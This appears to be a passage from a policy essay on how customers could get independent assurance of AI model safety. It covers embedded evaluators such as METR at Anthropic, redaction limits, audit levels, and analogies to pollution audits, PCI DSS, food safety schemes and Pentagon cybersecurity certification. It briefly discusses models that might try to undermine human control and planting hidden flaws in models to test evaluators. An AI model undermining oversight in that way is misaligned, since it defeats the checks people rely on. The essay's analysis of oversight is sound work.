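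The public and private versions of a risk report can differ in emphasis too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in each version in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

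A reader of the public version would reasonably have assumed a number further from 2, though no one has shown that anything in that version was false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding would have mattered to a customer whose contract depended on the threshold.

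### Evaluators inside the company

By November METR was working under different terms, with staff inside Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want such access. Until recently they often got only the finished model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch accidents during training or internal use. Anthropic's August report likewise treats catastrophic misalignment as more likely to do harm through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. A bank's tests of the product it had bought, however careful, would not cover that internal use.

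Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and company equipment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

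OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed subject. The four evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms for a single evaluator.

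| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length or size | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the evaluators see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
| What the developer can have removed | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
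| What the evaluators can tell readers about the limits | Whether redactions mattered to the findings | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions mattered |

Two more restrictions at OpenAI could hide things customers would care about. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will still see them.

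Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics say the evaluators' access falls short of that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She values those conversations because staff "tell you what you're missing". If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

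The criticism seems fair, though a short trial is also a sensible way to start something new. Most of the restrictions also have an ordinary business reason, but customers can't tell from outside whether a developer is using a restriction for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment under its deeper access there, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a plausible reason that somebody worried about AI safety might even welcome. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

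So the customer gets a verdict from people who have seen the evidence, but the customer can't check their reasoning. The customer now has to decide whether to trust METR rather than whether to trust Anthropic. That is probably easier, because METR doesn't sell the model, but METR's judgement is now a credence quality too.

### Four levels of assurance

Customers would find such verdicts easier to use if each came with a statement of how hard the evaluator had been able to look. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. At the higher ones they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its decision-making and security. The last column here is an inference about what a customer could safely conclude from a favourable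 audit:

| Level | What the auditor does | State in January 2026 | What a customer could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice | The published results for this model are probably right, if the developer gave the auditor honest information |
| 2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The developer probably follows its own safety policy, including for models it has not released |
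| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible | The same with more confidence, though a determined deception might still succeed |
| 4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible | The developer has not misled the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced models and level 2 for those closest to the frontier. METR's October review of the misalignment claims probably belongs near the bottom of this scale, because it relied on a document Anthropic wrote. METR's later work inside Anthropic looks more like level 2.

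A customer could specify an audit level in a contract. A requirement for "an independent audit" would let a developer satisfy its promise under the White House accord with a level 1 review, whereas a requirement for "a level 2 audit" would require access across the company. The levels would also stop a lighter review from passing for a deeper one, as the weak certificate did in the earlier example when it drove out the strict one.

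But the levels describe how far an auditor can trust its information, and customers mainly want to know whether the model is dangerous. An auditor could reach level 4 and be certain that nobody had lied, but still not know whether the model is dangerous. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had all seen the evidence on AI-assisted research, and both groups were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Cotra argues that this makes it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

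That objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for other parts of a standard. An auditor can be quite sure whether a developer ran the tests it listed, kept to its thresholds and reported every result.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Access and skill don't help if the evaluator would rather not report bad news. In a very different industry, economists have tested what happens when someone other than the inspected company chooses and pays the auditor.

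The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a new auditing system and left the others under the old one.

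The new system changed several things at once:

- The experiment assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Other technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Even if all 7 factories reported in every hundred were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A pass therefore gave almost no information, since it lowered the chance of a violation from 59 per cent to 56 at best.

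Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than a few bad auditors, were responsible for the false reports. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

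The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all of them at once. The repeat measurements may have accounted for most of the effect and random assignment for little, or the reverse.

### What AI customers could copy

Customers could share the cost of audits by paying into a fund that hires evaluators and assigns them to developers. A developer would have to agree to let the evaluators in, but customers could make that a condition of buying, and agreeing would burden the developer much less than delaying a release.

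Part of this is already happening without a fund. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Even with these measures, a developer could choose which evaluators to invite back.

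Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there are few qualified evaluators, and they aren't interchangeable. A group that specialises in biology can't easily take over a study of a model's inner workings. But even a draw among three or four groups would take the choice away from the developer, and one group can handle several developers. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, which also brings customers closer to being able to compare developers.

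Repeat checks would be worth paying for if they caught enough lenient evaluations. Suppose an evaluator could earn an extra $2 million in future work by going easy on a developer, but would lose $15 million if the fund found out. If the fund repeated 20 per cent of evaluations and always detected leniency, the expected loss would be $3 million, and the evaluator would do better to be honest. If the second team detected it only half the time, the expected loss would fall to $1.5 million, and the fund would have to repeat about 27 per cent of evaluations for the expected loss to exceed the $2 million gain.

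Telling whether a developer has met the standard is the difficult part. Two competent teams could evaluate the same model and honestly disagree, so a different answer wouldn't prove that the first team had cheated. A pollution reading is easier to check, because a second team can repeat the measurement with an instrument at the same chimney. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

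The fund could partly solve this problem by having somebody train models with deliberate, hidden flaws and mixing them in with ordinary ones for evaluators to examine. If an evaluator examined 20 flawed models, a method that catches 60 per cent of flaws would find about 12, and one that catches 30 per cent about 6. That would give customers a direct estimate of the catch rate, which they can't get from experience. The estimate would probably be too high, because planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

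Security is another obstacle to choosing evaluators by lot, because a developer is very unlikely to let strangers see its most valuable secrets. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce staff member before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The fund could let developers object to individual evaluators on those grounds, but an independent person would need to rule on the objections. Otherwise, developers could use them to exclude strict evaluators.

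Finally, the Gujarat regulator could punish or close a factory that broke the limit, so honest readings gave the owners a reason to clean up. A customers' fund could only publish its findings. If a popular model failed, the customers would still have to enforce the standard themselves by dropping that model, and each would again be tempted to wait for the others.

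## What happened when other buyers demanded one standard

Large buyers in other industries have tried to impose a standard on their suppliers. General Motors and the US government wanted compatibility, while the card networks, food retailers and the Defense Department wanted assurance, which is closer to what AI customers would ask for.

### General Motors' factory network

In the early 1980s General Motors (GM) owned about 40,000 programmable machines and instruments, but only about 15 per cent of them could exchange data outside their own process. Each supplier used its own protocol, or set of rules for exchanging data, so GM had to pay for custom wiring and software whenever it wanted one company's robot to work with another's controller. In 1980 GM began developing a common protocol, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP), and it later told suppliers that it would stop buying equipment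 that didn't conform.

GM's share of the market for factory equipment is hard to establish, but it was one of the biggest customers. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* puts the cost of its whole automation drive at nearly $45 billion. Nearly all suppliers joined the standardization effort because GM was the "big Gorilla" of the industry, according to Linear Motion Tips' *From the IMTS Show floor*. About twenty showed machines exchanging data at a Detroit trade fair in 1985, and a laboratory in Michigan tested whether products conformed to the standard.

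The standard itself was the problem. Engineer on Disk's *Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP)*, a set of engineering course notes, explains that the standard was so broad that hardware and software for it became complex and expensive. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 loosely defined the application layer, which determines what a message means to the machine that receives it. Version 3.0 was meant to fix this but caused more disagreement. It also didn't work with equipment built for version 2.1, so early buyers were stuck with outdated equipment and other factories had a reason to wait.

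Meanwhile offices were buying Ethernet, a simpler way of connecting computers. GM's engineers had passed over Ethernet because it couldn't guarantee that a message would arrive within a fixed time, which matters on an assembly line. But Ethernet had far more customers to share the cost of designing its chips. If a chip costs $10 million to design, that adds $500 to the cost of each connection when suppliers sell 20,000 to factories, but only $5 when they sell 2 million to offices. To save that much, many factories will put up with some delay.

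Ten years after GM started, *The Map Solution In The General Motors Oshawa, Ontario Car Body Assembly* (Storoshchuk and Daly, 1990) still described MAP at a Canadian GM plant as a pilot project, with some results moving into full production. Tech Monitor reported that GM was to take a smaller role in the MAP users' group, whose two main funders wanted to stop paying for it. GM was also becoming a less important customer. According to the Tuck School, its share of the car market fell from 48 to 36 per cent under Roger Smith, who ran the company for most of the 1980s. MAP's message format survived, and electricity companies use it in substations today.

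### The government's order to buy OSI

The US government had an even bigger budget and could back its demand with regulation. In September 1986, representatives of 19 government organisations began work on a common specification for the networks they bought, according to *History of Computer Communications*. They based it on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols from the international standards bodies, and called it the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. It became compulsory for new network purchases and major upgrades on 15 August 1990, the date given in *GOSIP Overview*. Suppliers without OSI products then risked losing their federal sales.

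Suppliers built the products, and NIST, the government's standards institute, arranged for laboratories to test them. But many agencies already used TCP/IP, the internet protocols developed with Defense Department funding. The first version of GOSIP covered only email and file transfer, while TCP/IP also let people log in to remote computers. An agency that switched would have paid for new equipment that did less and that most of the people it communicated with didn't use.

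The order also had a loophole. According to an account quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), a message to a mailing list on internet history, network administrators pointed out that the order covered only what they bought, so they could buy OSI products and keep running TCP/IP. In a reply, Andy recalls a plan for adopting GOSIP and is sure that it was set aside once the requirement to have a plan had been met. The rules were confusing enough that *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) set out to clarify them in the month they took effect.

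The number of computers on the internet grew from about 313,000 in October 1990 to nearly 5 million in January 1995. The government stopped requiring OSI in 1995.

GM and the government made some of the same mistakes. Both specified technology that suppliers had not finished inventing, whereas the computer companies of 1995 could examine two working discs. Each also faced a cheaper rival standard, most of whose customers it did not control. In the government's case, the officials who issued the order did not have to use the networks themselves.

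AI customers could easily repeat that last mistake. A bank's purchasing department might approve only tested models while its programmers used an untested one through their own accounts. The rival standard is less of a worry, because a bank can benefit from a well-tested model even if nobody else insists on one, whereas an agency gained nothing from an OSI network if it had nobody to exchange messages with.

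### Card networks combine their rules

Around 2000, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB each had its own security programme for shops that took its cards. A shop that accepted all five could face five sets of rules about the same computers. In December 2004 the networks published a joint standard, PCI DSS, which has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and restricting who can see them. In 2006 they set up a council to maintain it.

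Like the cloud distributors, the card networks control a route to customers. Shops pay them, so they are not buyers in the ordinary sense. Few large shops could do without them, because together they handled nearly all American credit card spending.

The council writes the standard and approves assessors, but each network sets its own penalties. In late 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each of their large merchants that had not shown compliance. The banks could pass the cost on to the merchants. The fine was small for a national retailer, but Visa also made some fee discounts conditional on compliance, and these were probably worth more. By Visa's count, 77 per cent of the largest American merchants had shown compliance by the end of 2007, up from about 12 per cent in early 2006.

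The largest merchants had to have an assessment every year, usually from an approved firm that they chose and paid, while small ones filled in a questionnaire. Several companies that passed suffered huge thefts:

| Company | When it passed | Card numbers stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Hannaford, a supermarket chain | February 2008, during the theft | 4.2 million |
| Heartland, a payment processor | April 2008, months before it discovered the theft | About 130 million |
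| Target, a retailer | September 2013, two months before the theft | 40 million |

Visa defended the standard by saying that the companies had fallen out of compliance. Its chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said in 2009 that Visa had yet to find a breached company that was compliant at the time of the breach. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because full compliance is hard to sustain. PCI DSS has more than 200 requirements. If a company meets each of them on 99.5 per cent of days, and lapses are independent, it meets all 200 on only about 37 per cent of days. Investigators who look hard enough after a theft will usually find a lapse, but they would also find one at most companies that had no theft.

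Better evidence comes from comparing companies. Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2009 that 81 per cent of the victims subject to PCI DSS had not been compliant. Whether this shows a benefit from compliance depends on how many of all the companies subject to the standard complied. If half did, a compliant company was about a quarter as likely to be breached as a non-compliant one. If only 19 per cent did, compliant companies were just as likely to be breached as the rest. Companies that take security seriously would also have complied more readily, and would have had fewer breaches even without the standard. So PCI DSS probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

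The card networks later got a clearer result without any assessors. From October 2015, if a counterfeit card was used in an American shop, either the shop or the card's bank bore the loss, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by December 2018 losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 76 per cent at shops that had installed chip readers, though some of the thieves moved to online shopping, where chips don't help. A chip reader either works or doesn't, and a shop without one paid for the fraud itself, but nobody has an equivalent device for AI safety.

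### Food plants with excellent scores

Food retailers chose mutual recognition instead of a single standard. The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI), which they founded in 2000, checks private food safety schemes against common criteria. In 2007 Carrefour, Tesco, Walmart and several other chains agreed to accept a certificate from any of four recognised schemes. In February 2008 Walmart, which sold perhaps a fifth of America's groceries, gave suppliers of its own-brand foods until July 2009 to get such a certificate. Suppliers choose and pay the firms that certify them.

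A plant could get a high audit score and still be unsafe. The Peanut Corporation of America made peanut paste in Georgia for Kellogg and many other companies. In 2008 it paid an auditor from AIB International, who rated the plant "superior". The New York Times later reported that he was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts were prone to salmonella. That winter, salmonella from the company's products made at least 714 people ill, and nine died.

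Federal inspectors then found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella twelve times in 2007 and 2008. The company had shipped the products anyway, in some cases after a second test came back negative. A public register of tests, like the one AI customers could ask for, would have made the positive results harder to hide.

Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the peanut company's Georgia plant in 2002 and its Texas plant in 2006, and both times decided not to buy. A careful buyer could therefore see the problem. But Nestlé's refusal protected only Nestlé's customers, because the company kept selling to other buyers.

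In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and another "superior" rating. The farm had begun cleaning its cantaloupes on a machine built for potatoes, and it never used the machine's chlorine spray. The first known victim fell ill six days after the audit. Listeria on the melons eventually made 147 people ill and killed 33 of them.

These two audits are evidence against relying on auditors who work for the company they inspect, which was also the problem with the old pollution audits in Gujarat. The GFSI-recognised schemes kept that arrangement, although they require certifiers to be accredited. Neither audit was part of a recognised scheme, so they don't prove that recognition failed.

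There is little sign that the schemes made American food much safer overall. In the areas the government monitors, laboratories confirmed about 16 salmonella infections per 100,000 people in 2008 and about 17 in 2019. Better testing may have hidden an improvement, and many infections come from raw meat or home kitchens. After the peanut outbreak, Congress stopped leaving the matter to buyers and passed a law, signed in January 2011, that requires most food plants to identify and control hazards.

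### The Pentagon tries outside assessors

The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 private companies and is the only likely buyer for much of what they make. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, explains how the department came to want outside checks on its contractors. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified information have to meet 110 security requirements, and the department used to accept their own statements that they did. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not meeting the requirements consistently.

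Judging by one contractor's scores, a company's assessment of itself could be very inaccurate. In 2021 MORSECORP gave itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP took nearly a year to correct the figure, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's fraud claims. This may have been an unusually bad case, since the government chooses which cases to pursue.

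The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, simplified it after small companies complained about the cost, and started it on 10 November 2025. It has three levels:

| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who was to assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company |
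| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The government, every three years |

A company without the required level can't win the contract. A buyer can't make a stronger threat than that, and it doesn't need other buyers to agree. But the first phase required only self-assessments, and outside assessments at level 2 were to begin on a large scale on 10 November 2026.

They did not begin, because the Department of War suspended the second phase on 13 July. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says the costs were prohibitive for small businesses and were driving them away, and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. Michael Duffey, who runs purchasing, says the pause will keep suppliers that the department badly needs and would have lost under the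 rules.

There were too few assessors. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 77,000 companies would need an outside assessment. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorised firms, with 290 people qualified to lead an assessment. Assessing all 77,000 companies in one three-year cycle would have required each of those people to lead almost 90 assessments a year. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for the shortage. The department may have caused some of the shortage itself, because firms have little reason to train assessors for a programme that keeps changing.

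GAO also mentions slow updates, a problem that AI customers would meet sooner. The programme tests companies against security requirements from 2020, although NIST published a new version in 2024. The programme's training bodies told GAO that they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams after a rule change. AI changes so much in a year that an evaluator trained on last year's tests might be looking for the wrong thing.

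The accreditation body, The Cyber AB, told the department that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing could replace outside verification. Its income depends on the programme, but the inspector general's findings support its position. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by a former chief information officer of the department, also argues against loosening the standard. But *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favoured the pause. Many respondents were presumably contractors who would have had to pay.

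According to Harper, Davies also told a cybersecurity conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment checks a company at one moment and attackers keep changing their methods. She is right, as the breaches at Hannaford and Target showed. But that is a reason to check more often, and the department is checking less. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, accurately sums up the results of two surveys from August. Companies that sell compliance products and services ran both surveys, so they had an interest in finding a gap.

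By late October the Department of War's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term changes, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports, but outside assessment remained suspended. The department still requires self-assessments and says it will do some assessments itself. Officials also have to remove the outside-assessment requirement from existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors that had already paid for an assessment therefore lost much of the advantage they had hoped to gain and may be slower to comply next time.

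The department could be strict with Anthropic that year because OpenAI and xAI were ready to take over, but it had no replacements for thousands of small manufacturers.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Buyers' strength | One standard? | Did sellers comply on paper? | Did function or safety improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's MAP | One very large customer | Briefly, in several incompatible versions | Many did | In a few plants |
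| GOSIP | The whole federal government | Yes, until 1995 | Yes, and agencies bought the products | Very little, because agencies kept using TCP/IP |
| PCI DSS | Networks with nearly all card spending | Yes, and it has lasted | Most large merchants did | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| GFSI | Several of the largest food retailers | No, by choice: several recognised schemes | Widely | Unclear |
| CMMC | The only buyer of many products | Yes | By self-assessment; outside checks suspended | Too early to say |

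The buyer's size wasn't enough in any of the five cases, though five cases can't support much of a theory. GM, the federal government and the Pentagon were enormous customers, and all three eventually retreated. The card networks did better, perhaps because merchants needed them more than the networks needed any one merchant.

Buyers also got compliance on paper much more easily than they got what they wanted. Agencies bought OSI products they didn't use, and food plants got excellent audit scores in the months before people died. In the two compatibility cases, engineers could at least see that the networks weren't carrying much traffic, but customers of a badly audited peanut plant had no such warning.

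These cases are also a biased sample, because people write about standards that failed expensively or came before a disaster, and rarely about ones that suppliers adopted without trouble. The grocery bar code is one of the latter. Food manufacturers and supermarkets agreed on it in 1973, big discount chains later required it from their suppliers, and it worked. If the table included it instead of MAP, large buyers would look better at getting compatibility. The assurance cases have the same bias on a smaller scale, because Target's certificate is famous only because of the theft. Thousands of certified companies had no theft, and the standard may have prevented one at some of them.

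### Which case AI most resembles

PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data, is probably the closest match. A few card networks control an important route to the market, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do for AI models. The networks compete, but they agreed on one text and each enforces it separately, which is roughly the arrangement that would carry the least legal risk for cloud distributors. The standard concerns something customers can't see, and most of the checking is done by outside assessors paid by the company they assess. A theft also harms people who had no say in the shop's security, such as the cardholder and the bank that must replace the card.

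The best argument against this comparison is that cloud companies depend on AI developers more than the developers depend on them. A supermarket that lost the right to take cards would lose much of its business within days, while Visa would lose very little. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, it would hurt its own business, and Anthropic could still sell Claude directly and through two other clouds. On that view, the cloud companies are more like the Pentagon in July 2026. They could announce a demanding rule, find that it was holding back suppliers they needed, and suspend it before it took effect.

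This objection is strong against any rule that would keep a model off the market for months, and CMMC is the better guide to how such a rule would work. The objection matters less for lighter demands, such as a published audit. Visa got most large merchants to comply with modest fines and some discounts, and there is no obvious reason a cloud company couldn't offer a developer better terms in return for a stricter audit.

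Even then, AI customers would lack evidence that the card networks had. Thieves steal card numbers every year, so the networks could study each breach and revise the standard. A safety standard for AI is supposed to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, so whoever writes it would have to improve it mostly without such evidence.
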